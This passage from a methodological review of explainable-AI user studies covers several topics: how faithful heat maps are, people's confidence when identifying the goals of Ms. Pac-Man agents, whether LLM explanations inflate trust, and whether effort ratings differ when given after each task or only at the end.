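The third column assumes that the true correlation between ratings and ability is the same in every group. This favors the low groups, because correlations shrink when people differ less in ability. With luck removed, the standard deviation of ability is about .22 in the 100% group but only .06 in the 55% group. The last column allows for this by assuming that a given gain in ability raises ratings by the same amount in every group, which seems the more natural meaning of "equally informative".

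On either assumption, the study had little chance of detecting a correlation in the two least faithful groups. With about 50 people, a correlation must reach roughly .28 to be statistically significant, and even a true correlation of .20 would reach that only about a quarter of the time. The .22 for helpfulness in the 55% group is no smaller than expected if ratings worked as well there as with perfect heat maps. The near-zero correlations at 70% and 55% are therefore not evidence that ratings stop working when explanations are wrong.

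The 85% group is the best test of that claim, because some of its members predicted well and their scores were reasonably reliable. Its correlations between ratings and prediction were mostly near zero, compared with an expected .31 or .22. This is some evidence that ratings lose their value when explanations are slightly wrong. A plausible reason is that someone can learn the right rule from slightly misplaced heat maps but still find them confusing and rate them poorly. But the evidence comes from 51 people, and a fall from .35 to zero between two groups of this size would have a p-value of about .07. The five ratings were also so similar that five low correlations are little more evidence than one.

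These estimates are rough. The formula assumes that all questions are equally hard, and it gives too low a figure if they aren't. Kadlec and colleagues recommend at least 30 questions per person for their method, but this test had 20. Baer and colleagues also used rank correlations, which behave slightly differently. Still, accounting for these problems is unlikely to raise the reliability from .21 to a good level. By the same formulas, a test would need about 300 questions to reach a reliability of .80 in the 55% group, compared with 14 in the 100% group.

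The same difficulty affects a second exploratory result. Within the 100% group, ratings correlated with accuracy at .21 to .33 among the 23 people who scored at least 80%, and at −.15 to .10 among the other 28. Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may be informative only for people who already predict well, but they warn that the halves are small. With 23 people, even a correlation of .33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to about .65. People in the lower half were mostly guessing or close to it, so ratings again had little to correlate with. It would be more useful to know whether the people who caught on gave higher ratings, on average, than those who didn't.

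People gave all five ratings only once, after 40 questions, so it is unclear from the study whether they lacked insight into their own understanding or had lost track of it by the end. They also had to judge themselves partly on the last 20 questions, for which they got no feedback.

### Good predictions from a wrong rule

The written descriptions in the final survey tested whether people could explain the AI and not just predict it. Two coders compared each answer with the true rule. They counted an answer as right if it mentioned local peaks or valleys, and as wrong if it named something else, such as the overall trend or the position of the highlighted areas. They agreed on 173 of the 200 answers at first and settled the rest by discussion.

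| Overlap | Right pattern | Wrong pattern | No pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

For whole groups, the written rules and the predictions lead to similar conclusions, since both were much better in the two groups with the most faithful explanations. For individuals, they often disagreed. Of the 23 people in the 100% group who scored at least 80% on prediction, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none.

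Some of them probably knew more than they could put into words, since the shape of an abstract line is hard to describe. Others may have used a shortcut. A line usually climbs as it enters an upward bump, so a person who checked only whether the line was rising at the start of the highlighted area would often be right. They might then describe the rule as an upward trend, which the coders would mark as wrong. Such a person can score well on lines like these without understanding the rule, as people can by matching pictures in the guessing task. But they might fail to predict this AI on lines where a rise no longer accompanies a peak.

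Some people showed the opposite mismatch, naming the right pattern but scoring below 80%. With perfect heat maps, this happened to two of the 14 people who named the right pattern, compared with nine of 17 at 85% overlap. Some of those nine may have named the pattern by luck, since the coders could accept a brief mention of "peaks". Others may have known the rule but applied it in the wrong place, because their heat maps pointed slightly to one side. People in this kind of test use the explanation to answer every question, so their accuracy depends on the quality of each explanation as well as on what they have learned about the AI.

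This matters when researchers use prediction to compare explanation methods. People may predict better with one method because they learned more about the AI, or just because the method made each case easier to read. Asking them to write down the AI's rule helps to separate the two. The 85% group did at least as well on this as the 100% group, with 17 right answers against 14, although its average prediction accuracy was lower. The difference in accuracy was inconclusive and the counts are small, so these results don't show that slightly faulty heat maps teach the rule just as well, but they do show that neither measure can replace the other.

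A low score on the written rules doesn't show whether the participant misread the heat map or the heat map itself was wrong. If a misplaced heat map highlights a stretch where the line happens to slope, a participant who says the AI looks at slopes has read the explanation accurately. The coders still counted this answer as wrong, because slopes did not separate the classes.

*Measures for explainable AI* recommends that people who predict a system's output also rate their confidence and explain their reasons. Baer and colleagues asked for reasons only once, at the end, and did not ask participants how confident they were in each prediction. Asking for both during the test might have revealed who was using a shortcut and who knew they were guessing.

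## Confidence: explanations of trained agents

Baer and colleagues asked people about their understanding only once, at the end. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, Towers and colleagues asked for a confidence rating with every answer, so we can check whether people knew which of their answers were right. With the best of the four kinds of explanation, people could tell to a small extent. With the other three, their confident answers were hardly more accurate than their other answers, and with two of those three, the confident answers were about as accurate as guesses.

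### Four explanations of the same game

The programs in this study learned by reinforcement learning, trying out moves and gradually favouring the ones that led to more reward. Three of them earned points for doing what they were meant to do, such as eating a dot or surviving another time step. The program that was meant to lose lives lost half a point for every time step it survived.

Someone debugging a trained agent may know its next move without knowing what goal the move serves. The study therefore tested whether people could identify the goal when shown a moment in the game and one of four explanations.

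| Explanation | Name in the study | What participants saw | User accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | Dataset Similarity Explanation | The program playing on from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% |
| Reward forecast | TRD Summarisation | Text and a chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% |
| Next-move sentence | Optimal Action Description | A description of its next action | 28.7% |
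| Heat map | SARFA | The parts of the screen that most influenced its next action | 22.5% |

Guessing would give 25%. Some of these averages also depend heavily on a single goal. With the reward forecast, people identified the program that lost lives 50.5% of the time, because it was the only one whose forecast included negative rewards. On the other three goals they averaged about 30%. With the next-move sentence, they identified the survival goal 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" for 36% of all their answers, so part of that success came from choosing it often.

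The heat map misled people in a more consistent way. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. People seem to have drawn the wrong conclusions from the highlighted areas.

### Accuracy at each level of confidence

The table shows how often people were right at each confidence level, with the number of answers in brackets. Each explanation received 400 answers.

| Confidence | Training video | Reward forecast | Next-move sentence | Heat map |
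|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unconfident | 80% (5) | 56% (16) | 56% (9) | 21% (14) |
| Unconfident | 31% (32) | 31% (72) | 29% (42) | 17% (83) |
| Neutral | 49% (92) | 33% (132) | 29% (129) | 25% (115) |
| Confident | 56% (213) | 37% (149) | 30% (172) | 24% (143) |
| Very confident | 60% (58) | 35% (31) | 21% (48) | 24% (45) |

The top and bottom rows contain few answers, so Towers and colleagues merged the two lowest confidence levels and the two highest. Accuracy then rises with confidence for the training video, from 38% to 49% to 57%, but falls for the next-move sentence, from 33% to 29% to 28%.

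The rise from 38% to 57% is probably real. If all the answers were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Each person gave four answers per explanation, so the true probability is somewhat higher. The fall is much less certain, because a fall of its size would arise by chance more than 40% of the time. It is safer to conclude that confidence was uninformative with the next-move sentence than that confident people were more likely to be wrong.

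### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be wrong in two ways. People can be too sure overall, or they can be sure of the wrong answers. The **calibration gap** measures how far they are too sure overall:

calibration gap = mean confidence − share of answers that are correct

A positive gap means overconfidence. **Discrimination** is the chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one. To calculate it, a researcher pairs every right answer with every wrong one:

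discrimination = (pairs where the right answer has more confidence + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

A score of 1 means that people were always more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and 0.5 means that their confidence did not predict whether they were right. A score below 0.5 means that they tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten questions and get six right. Anna is 80% confident in each right answer and 55% confident in each wrong one. Ben is 60% confident in each right answer and 85% confident in each wrong one.

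| | Mean confidence | Share correct | Calibration gap | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (6 × 80 + 4 × 55) / 10 = 70% | 60% | 10 points | 24/24 = 1 |
| Ben | (6 × 60 + 4 × 85) / 10 = 70% | 60% | 10 points | 0/24 = 0 |

Anna and Ben are both slightly overconfident on average, but Anna's confidence shows exactly which answers to check, while anyone who relied on Ben's would check the wrong ones. A study that reported only average confidence would not show this difference.

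The gap can also be zero for someone who is far too sure of some answers and far too unsure of others, because the errors cancel out. A common alternative, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Anna's error by this measure is 34 points and Ben's is 58.

People in the Ms. Pac-Man study were clearly overconfident with the heat map. They marked 188 of their 400 answers as confident or very confident, and got 24% of those 188 right. Nobody can calculate the exact gap between their confidence and their correctness, because "Confident" doesn't correspond to a percentage.

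Discrimination depends only on the order of the ratings, so the counts in the table above are enough to calculate it. It is about .56 for the training video, .53 for the heat map, .51 for the reward forecast and .47 for the next-move sentence. Only the video's score is clearly different from .5. These scores pool everyone's answers, so they also reflect differences between generally confident and generally cautious people.

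People who are guessing should score near .5, because luck decides which of their answers are right and they can't tell which those will be. The low discrimination with the heat map and the next-move sentence is therefore expected and doesn't show a failure of self-knowledge. The problem is that so many people felt confident when they were doing no better than guessing.

The confidence result for the reward forecast is harder to excuse. More than a third of the correct answers with this forecast came from the goal with negative rewards. People who had noticed the minus sign had good reason to be more confident in those answers, but their confidence was barely higher.

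### Ratings after each explanation

These are the average stage ratings, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | User accuracy | Overall confidence | Ease of identifying goals | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next-move sentence | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heat map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

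The training video came first on all three ratings and for accuracy, so a researcher could have used any of the ratings to pick the best method. The reward forecast came last on all three ratings, although it was second for accuracy. This mismatch is less serious than it looks, because the forecast's advantage came from one goal that people could identify by a minus sign. The forecast helped little with the other three goals, so a low rating was fair.

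The next-move sentence is the bigger problem because people rated their understanding about the same with it (3.50) as with the video (3.56), yet they were right 29% of the time with the sentence and 53% with the video. The wording of the question may be partly responsible. It asked "How well did the explanation help you understand the agent's goal?", but the answer options didn't mention the goal, so people may have rated how well they understood the sentence itself, which is easy to understand without knowing the goal.

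Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reports can't determine whether an explanation is effective, partly because people's ratings did not correlate with their accuracy. The missing correlation is weak evidence, for the same reason as in the study by Baer and colleagues. Each person answered only four questions per explanation, and with every method except the video, people's scores varied about as much as chance would produce. Even for the video, the formula from Kadlec and colleagues gives a reliability of only about .35. The comparison between methods is better evidence, because each method's average is based on 400 answers.

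The overall confidence ratings for each stage were also about a quarter to a third of a point lower than the immediate ratings, though they put the methods in the same order. The immediate ratings averaged 3.72 for the video, 3.52 for the next-move sentence, 3.31 for the heat map and 3.27 for the forecast. Comparing an immediate rating from one study with a stage rating from another could therefore create a difference between explanations that are equally good.

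### Why an explanation can raise confidence without understanding

People judge how well they know something indirectly, from cues. One of the strongest is fluency, which is how easily they process an answer or a text. *Comparing Mental Effort, Difficulty, and Confidence Appraisals in Problem-Solving* (Hoch, Sidi and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which this cue misled people. In one, by Kelley and Jacoby, participants solved anagrams after seeing some of the solutions. They solved those anagrams faster and judged them easier, although the anagrams themselves were no easier. In another, by Ackerman and Zalmanov, people were more confident in quick solutions even when speed was unrelated to correctness.

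Ease is often a good cue to understanding, because people usually answer faster when they know the answer. But a well-written explanation can be easy to read even if the reader learns nothing from it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that readers find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that text written by a language model made AI visualisations feel more understandable and the AI more trustworthy, which could be because readers understood more or because the text was fluent.

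Fluency may have played a part in the Ms. Pac-Man study too. Right answers took longer than wrong ones only when participants saw the next-move sentence (p = .029). If participants also felt surer of their quick answers, they would have been slightly more confident when wrong, which matches the observed trend. But this was one significant result in four tests, and the trend may also be due to chance.

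#### The illusion of explanatory depth

Readers may also overrate their understanding. Rozenblit and Keil found in 2002 that people do this with everyday objects, and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. Next they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

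People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the mechanism. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general boastfulness can't be the whole reason. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people replace a hard question with an easier one, such as considering whether they could operate a device when asked how it works.

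People can make a similar substitution with explanations of AI. Someone who has read that Ms. Pac-Man will turn left can follow the game for a moment, and may mistake this for knowing what the program was rewarded for in training. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also be overconfident because they believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

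Researchers could also borrow a possible remedy from the 2002 procedure by having participants write down how the system works before they rate their understanding. But writing an explanation changes what people think of their own understanding, so these ratings aren't comparable with ratings from studies that skip this step.

#### Longer explanations from language models

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether an explanation's length alone raises confidence. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Each of 301 people saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right, so the study measured their confidence in the model's answers rather than in their own.

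With the models' ordinary explanations, people's discrimination was .59 to .60. The probabilities that the models themselves assigned to their answers, which participants could not see, had a discrimination of .75 to .78. People also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. (Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" for the difference between people's confidence and the model's, which is not the gap defined above.)

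In the length experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Confidence rose with each increase in length, but the longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was .54 with long explanations and .57 with none.

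Both scores are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers assigned the phrases "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure" regardless of how likely the answer was to be right. These phrases strongly affected people's confidence, so assigning them this way added noise. The comparison between lengths is still fair because the noise was present at every length.

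Steyvers and colleagues also reanalysed only the cases in which the same phrases happened to match the model's own probability, and found that both calibration and discrimination improved. People's accuracy did not improve on the exam questions, where they also chose an answer themselves, because they knew too little to do better than the model. They agreed with it 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases and the model in 39%.

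Explanations don't always raise confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people making decisions with AI advice rated their confidence at 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 with two kinds of explanation, and at 5.78 with none. They were 0.04 to 0.22 points more confident when the advice was right. This difference was statistically significant, but far too small to help anyone choose which decisions to check.

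*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) revealed the AI's help in stages and found a clearer mismatch between confidence and accuracy. People answered 37.0% of the questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Explanations then did not improve accuracy, although confidence had risen over the stages. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Unfounded confidence matters in practice because, when the AI disagreed with people, their odds of switching to its answer were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence they had before seeing it.

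### Confidence compared with difficulty and effort

Confidence can still be a good measure. In three online experiments with 746 people in total, Hoch and colleagues found that confidence was more strongly related to being right than ratings of difficulty or effort were.

One experiment used word problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one example, participants had to say how long a row of 25 soldiers is if they stand 3 metres apart. The answer is 72 metres, because there are 24 spaces between the soldiers, but many people think of 75. In another experiment, participants worked out which of seven geometric pieces was not needed to build a silhouette. In the third, they picked the rotated copy of a three-dimensional figure.

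Every participant gave one kind of immediate rating throughout, on a slider up to 100. The options were the effort they had invested, the effort the problem required, its difficulty, or their confidence in the answer. For each person, the researchers calculated how closely the rating followed success and response time from one problem to the next. These are the average correlations:

| Immediate rating | With a correct answer | With response time |
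|---|---|---|
| Effort invested | −.18 | .49 |
| Effort required | −.25 | .46 |
| Difficulty | −.32 | .41 |
| Confidence | .41 | −.21 |

Confidence predicted success significantly better than either effort rating. Difficulty ratings predicted it nearly as well as confidence, but over the three experiments they significantly outperformed only the rating of effort invested. This fits the slider study, where people who had given up could report little effort. Effort ratings seem to reflect how long a problem took more than whether the person solved it.

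The correlation between confidence and success also measures discrimination. It ignores ties, and a value of .41 means that the right answer had the higher confidence in about 70% of the remaining pairs. The same calculation on the pooled answers gives 59% for the training video, the best of the Ms. Pac-Man explanations.

People in these experiments were still badly calibrated. Their mean confidence was 81% on the word problems, where they got 56% right, and 68% on the silhouettes, where they got 42% right. On the rotation task, mean confidence was 81% and accuracy was 73%. So people's confidence can be 25 points too high on average and still help identify which of their answers are wrong. Difficulty ratings had a similar problem. The people who rated the word problems gave them a mean difficulty of only 30 out of 100, although they got 41% of them wrong.

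### When confidence is informative

Confidence ratings can identify wrong answers only if people have some basis for judging their answers. Hoch and colleagues chose problems that people could solve with enough thought, so someone who had found a convincing solution had reason to feel sure. The heat map in the Ms. Pac-Man study gave people no such basis. The same may apply to the guessing task with image models, where confidence was about the same for clear and tangled models, although people scored well above chance.

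Knowing the subject helps people judge an AI's answers, but they have to know the answer to the particular question. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants said whether they knew the answer to each problem immediately, might solve it with more time, or could not solve it. Those who knew the answer judged the AI's solution most accurately when they saw no explanation, while those who could not solve the problem did better with explanations. A general feeling of expertise is less useful. Steyvers and colleagues compared people who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% with those who rated it below 50%. Discrimination for GPT-3.5's answers was .600 in the first group and .579 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

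Discrimination also depends on the mix of questions. In Hoch's second experiment, success rates on individual silhouettes ranged from 8% to 81%. When difficulty varies that much, people can discriminate well just by noticing which problems look hard, without knowing whether they solved any particular one. Two explanations can therefore be compared on discrimination only if people answer the same questions with both, or sets that vary equally in difficulty.

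A rise in average confidence is the hardest result to interpret, because it could come from better understanding or from a text that is longer or easier to read. If accuracy rises by as much as confidence, the extra confidence is justified. If accuracy doesn't change, the explanation has made people surer of the same number of wrong answers, and they may be less willing to correct them.

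## One rating at the end or one after each task: weekday puzzles

In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people rated their confidence lower for a block of four questions than for the separate answers. Education researchers have found a larger gap with mental effort, usually in the other direction. People who solve a series of puzzles tend to rate their effort higher at the end than they did, on average, after each puzzle. The hard puzzles seem to dominate the final rating. In a study of explanations, a final rating could therefore favour a different explanation from the one that people found easier on most questions.

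### The same puzzles, rated twice

The main evidence comes from four experiments by van Gog, Kirschner and colleagues in *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement* (2012). Secondary school students worked out days of the week in their heads. A simple puzzle was: if yesterday was Tuesday, what day is tomorrow? (Thursday.) A complex one was: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The day before yesterday must be Sunday, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday.

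Students had one minute per puzzle and could not move on early. They rated their effort on Paas's nine-point scale. The puzzles are unrelated to AI, but they suit this purpose because everyone knows the days of the week, so prior knowledge has little effect on their difficulty.

In Experiment 1, 87 students each tried three simple and three complex puzzles. They solved 93% of the simple ones and 23% of the complex ones. The 44 students who rated their effort after every puzzle averaged 3.75. The other 43 rated their effort only once, after the sixth puzzle, and averaged 5.23.

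Some students got the simple puzzles first, some got the complex ones first, and the rest alternated between the two. Order had no significant effect on the end rating, so students don't seem to have rated only the last puzzles they saw. But the group that rated once had only about 11 students per order, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and results from a six-minute session are weak evidence about longer ones.

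In Experiment 2, 39 students rated their effort after each puzzle and again at the end. Their immediate ratings averaged 3.99 and their end ratings 4.87. The gap was smaller than in Experiment 1, but this time the same people gave both ratings, only minutes apart.

### How much the complex puzzles counted

A simple calculation shows how far the complex puzzles may have dominated. Suppose that people form an end rating by averaging their experience of the two kinds of puzzle, with weight w on the complex ones:

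end rating = w × mean for complex puzzles + (1 − w) × mean for simple puzzles

Rearranging gives

w = (end rating − simple mean) / (complex mean − simple mean)

Half the puzzles were complex, so a plain average would give w = 0.5. In Experiment 1, the immediate ratings averaged 2.03 for simple puzzles and 5.47 for complex ones, so w is (5.23 − 2.03)/(5.47 − 2.03), or about 0.93. In Experiment 2, the averages were 1.92 and 6.07, so w is (4.87 − 1.92)/(6.07 − 1.92), or about 0.71.

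This model is an illustration, not one that van Gog and colleagues proposed. The 0.93 combines ratings from two different groups, and sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 0.75 to 1.1. If the weight really was lower in Experiment 2, one reason may be that rating each puzzle helped students remember the easy ones. End ratings may therefore not be comparable between studies that also collect ratings after each task and studies that don't.

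Experiment 3 tested whether extra weight on complex puzzles explains the whole gap. If it does, the gap should disappear when all the puzzles are equally complex. Of 45 students, 22 got six simple puzzles and 23 got six complex ones, and everyone rated their effort after each puzzle and again at the end. Ratings for simple puzzles showed no significant gap (1.25 after each puzzle, 1.14 at the end), but for complex puzzles the end rating was still higher (5.46 after each puzzle, 6.00 at the end).

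Van Gog and colleagues take this as evidence against the weighting explanation. It counts against the two-level version above, but the complex puzzles may not all have felt equally hard. Students solved 34% of them, and a student who solved two and failed four may have given the failures extra weight.

The researchers suggest instead that people see the series as one long task. Six hard puzzles in a row could reasonably feel like more effort than any one of them. If so, end ratings would also depend on the number of questions in a study, and the same explanation could seem harder to use in a study with 20 questions than in one with five. None of the four experiments varied the number of puzzles, so this is untested. The researchers also suggest that bad experiences may generally leave a stronger impression than good ones, which would give the hard puzzles extra weight after all.

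### Telling people that a rating will come

Experiment 4 examined the role of memory. All 107 students did the mixed set of six puzzles and rated their effort only afterwards. About half gave a single rating. The others rated each puzzle from memory, on a list that said only "task 1", "task 2" and so on. The researchers had told about half of each group beforehand that they would have to report their effort.

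| | Simple puzzles, from memory | Complex puzzles, from memory | Average of the six | Single rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 2.28 | 5.87 | 4.08 | 4.68 |
| Not warned | 3.67 | 5.88 | 4.78 | 5.59 |

The warning lowered both kinds of rating. Among students who rated every puzzle, the whole drop came from the simple ones. Students without a warning had probably forgotten which puzzles were simple, and so rated some of them as if they were hard. Students with a warning remembered the simple puzzles about as well as if they had rated them immediately (2.28, compared with 2.03 in Experiment 1).

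Poor memory explains only part of the gap, because single ratings were still higher than the average of the six ratings even though both came after the last puzzle. The weighting formula gives 0.67 for students with a warning and 0.87 for those without.

This could affect user studies in which people rate several explanations in turn. Unless the instructions mention the ratings, participants don't expect them during the first block but do in later ones. The first explanation might then get a higher effort rating for that reason alone. Varying the order, as Ross and Towers and their colleagues did, keeps this from favouring any one explanation, though it still adds noise.

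### How a comparison can reverse

End-of-study ratings can distort a comparison between two explanations when users find most questions easy and a few very hard with one, but find all of them moderately hard with the other. If end ratings were always one point too high, the comparison would be unaffected.

Suppose people answer six questions with each of two explanations and rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 9. With explanation A, they rate five questions 2 and one question 8. With explanation B, they rate every question 4. The average is 3 for A and 4 for B, so A looks easier. But if the hardest question gets a weight of 0.7 in an end rating, the result is

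A: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2

B: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 = 4

Now B looks easier, by more than two points.

The weight of 0.7 on a single question is an assumption. The comparison reverses whenever that weight is above one third, which is twice the question's weight in a plain average of six. The puzzle experiments used three complex puzzles out of six, so their weights have to be converted to fit one hard question out of six. Each complex puzzle counted about 13 times as much as a simple one in Experiment 1 and about 2.5 times as much in Experiment 2. At those ratios, the hard question would get a weight of 0.73 or 0.33, and A's end rating would be 6.4 or 4.0. The comparison would clearly reverse at the first ratio and tie at the second.

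Explanations with A's profile exist. With the clear image model in the guessing task, for example, questions about size were easy and questions about rotation were nearly impossible. A reversal is therefore possible, but it has not yet been observed. In the image-model and Ms. Pac-Man studies, later ratings agreed in direction with earlier ones, but neither study tested for a reversal directly, because neither asked about difficulty after every question.

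The average may not be the right summary either. If one badly misunderstood case can do serious harm, a user might be better off with B. With a rating for every question, a researcher can calculate the average, the worst score or another summary. With only an end rating of 6.2, the researcher can't tell whether every question was fairly hard or one was extremely hard.

### Difficulty, interest and motivation

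In *Measuring cognitive load with subjective rating scales during problem solving* (2014), Schmeck, Opfermann and colleagues checked whether the gap also appears for difficulty ratings, which are more common than effort ratings in studies of explanations. They gave six weekday puzzles of increasing complexity to 168 university students in one experiment and 107 in another. After each puzzle and again at the end, students used seven-point scales to rate their effort, the difficulty, their interest ("I like such puzzles and riddles") and their motivation to do such puzzles in their free time.

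| | Experiment 1: average of immediate ratings | Experiment 1: end rating | Experiment 2: average of immediate ratings | Experiment 2: end rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 3.43 | 4.32 | 3.63 | 4.29 |
| Difficulty | 2.96 | 3.74 | 3.16 | 3.86 |
| Interest | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.48 | 3.40 |
| Motivation | 2.66 | 2.74 | 2.81 | 2.84 |

The gap for difficulty was about as large as the gap for effort. In the second experiment, 51 of the students got the puzzles in reverse order, from hardest to easiest, and the gap appeared in both orders. The weighting formula gives the three harder puzzles a weight of 0.69 to 0.80 across both experiments, for both effort and difficulty. These figures all come from comparing ratings by the same people, and they are close to the 0.71 from van Gog's second experiment, so 0.93 seems unusually high.

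Interest and motivation showed no significant gap. Schmeck and colleagues conclude that people judge effort and difficulty over the whole series, while their interest depends more on the type of puzzle. But they also note that interest varied little between puzzles, which could be enough to explain the result. In the first experiment, average interest fell only from 3.65 for the first puzzle to 3.28 for the last. If people had given the three harder puzzles a weight of 0.8, as they apparently did for effort, their end ratings would have been about 3.39 for interest and 2.70 for motivation, close to the actual 3.42 and 2.74.

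So people may summarise their interest the same way they summarise their effort. But the results rule out a general habit of choosing higher numbers at the end. They also suggest that one rating is enough for anything that hardly changes from question to question.

### Which puzzles shaped the end rating

Schmeck and colleagues also used regressions to find which immediate ratings best predicted the end ratings. In the first experiment, ratings of the fifth puzzle alone accounted for 43% of the variation in end ratings of effort, and ratings of the sixth alone accounted for 35% of the variation in end ratings of difficulty. Using the fifth and sixth together raised these figures to 51% and 48%. Adding two more puzzles to each model raised them only slightly, to 54% and 52%.

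These percentages are weaker evidence for weighting than they seem. Almost everyone gave the first puzzle the lowest possible rating, so it couldn't have predicted differences in people's end ratings even if each end rating were an exact average of the six puzzles. The size of the coefficients is more informative. In a plain average, one extra point on any puzzle would raise the end rating by a sixth of a point (0.17). In the fullest model for effort, an extra point went with a rise of 0.29 for the fifth puzzle, 0.23 for the sixth, 0.17 for the third and 0.13 for the fourth.

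The fourth puzzle asked what day yesterday was if the day after the day after tomorrow is three days before Sunday (the answer is Sunday). Only 19% of students solved it, fewer than any other puzzle, and they rated it harder than the fifth, yet it contributed least of the four. Difficulty alone can't explain that, and the last two puzzles may have gained some influence because they came last.

The second experiment could separate difficulty from position because it used both orders. The average rating of the three harder puzzles predicted the end ratings in both groups. The average rating of the three easier puzzles predicted only the end ratings of effort in the group that did the easy puzzles last (p = .036). Difficulty therefore seems to matter more than position in a series this short, but position may have some effect.

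### Ratings and performance

If one of the two methods reflected people's experience more accurately, it might also be more closely related to how many puzzles they solved. These are the correlations that Schmeck and colleagues found:

| | Experiment 1: immediate | Experiment 1: end | Experiment 2: immediate | Experiment 2: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | −.17 | −.15 | .07 | .00 |
| Difficulty | −.11 | −.08 | −.16 | −.18 |
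| Interest | .21 | .27 | .23 | .18 |
| Motivation | .22 | .25 | – | .16 |

The missing figure is a probable copying error in the paper, which prints exactly the same row of results for both experiments.

The timing of the ratings made almost no difference. Effort ratings were significantly related to performance only in the first experiment. Difficulty ratings were not significantly related to it in either experiment, although they came close in the second. Interest ratings were related to performance at least as closely as effort or difficulty ratings were. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer immediate ratings for finding out who did well.

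The test made it hard for any rating to show a strong correlation. Almost everyone solved the three easier puzzles, so only three were left to distinguish stronger solvers from weaker ones. The reliability of the score in the first experiment works out at only about .4. Ratings were much more useful for distinguishing between puzzles. Average rated effort rose from 1.1 for the first puzzle, which everyone solved, to 5.1 for the sixth, which 42% solved. As in the heat map study, ratings can be useful for comparing averages even when they are poor measures of individuals.

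### Are immediate ratings more accurate?

A gap between two ratings doesn't show which is more accurate. People often misjudge their own performance, and *Looking at Mental Effort Appraisals through a Metacognitive Lens* (Scheiter, Ackerman and Hoogerheide, 2020) raises the possibility that their effort ratings are biased too. Checking both ratings against an outside measure would help to settle the question.

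Ashburner and Risko (2021), in *Judgements of effort as a function of post-trial versus post-task elicitation*, compared ratings of effort with reading time. In two experiments, 32 and 48 students read blocks of 25 words aloud. The words and the frame (the layout of the whole block) were each either upright or rotated by 60 degrees. In an earlier study, people rated a block with both rotated as more effortful than one with only the words rotated, although they read both equally fast. They had given those ratings at the end, so Ashburner and Risko tested whether the mismatch would disappear if people rated each block straight after reading it.

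Participants rated 32 blocks this way on a seven-point scale, then rated each type of block at the end. Each cell shows the figure from the first experiment followed by the figure from the second.

| Words / frame | Reading time (seconds) | Immediate rating | End rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright / upright | 15.9 / 13.7 | 2.16 / 2.79 | 1.47 / 1.61 |
| Upright / rotated | 16.2 / 14.0 | 2.62 / 3.40 | 2.33 / 2.93 |
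| Rotated / upright | 17.2 / 14.9 | 3.15 / 3.90 | 2.78 / 3.40 |
| Rotated / rotated | 17.4 / 14.9 | 3.58 / 4.08 | 3.52 / 4.05 |

Immediate ratings matched reading times somewhat better than end ratings did. Reading times for the last two types did not differ significantly, but at the end people rated the fully rotated blocks 0.74 and 0.65 points more effortful. Their immediate ratings differed by 0.43 and 0.18 points, and the second difference was not significant. Rotating only the frame slowed people by less than half a second, but it raised end ratings by 0.86 and 1.32 points and immediate ratings by only 0.46 and 0.61.

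Other results were less clear. Rotating the words instead of the frame had a large effect on reading time, but immediate ratings were not much better than end ratings at reflecting it. Within each type of block, slower readers gave higher immediate ratings in the first experiment and in the combined data, but not in the second experiment alone. Reading time is also only a rough measure of effort, since people can read at the same speed while trying harder.

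Ashburner and Risko suggest that by the end, people rely less on what they experienced and more on what they believe should be hard. The procedure may have encouraged this, because for the end ratings people looked at sample blocks made up entirely of the word "WORD" and were told not to read them. A final questionnaire that shows a small picture of each AI explanation could have the same problem, because people might rate how complicated the picture looks.

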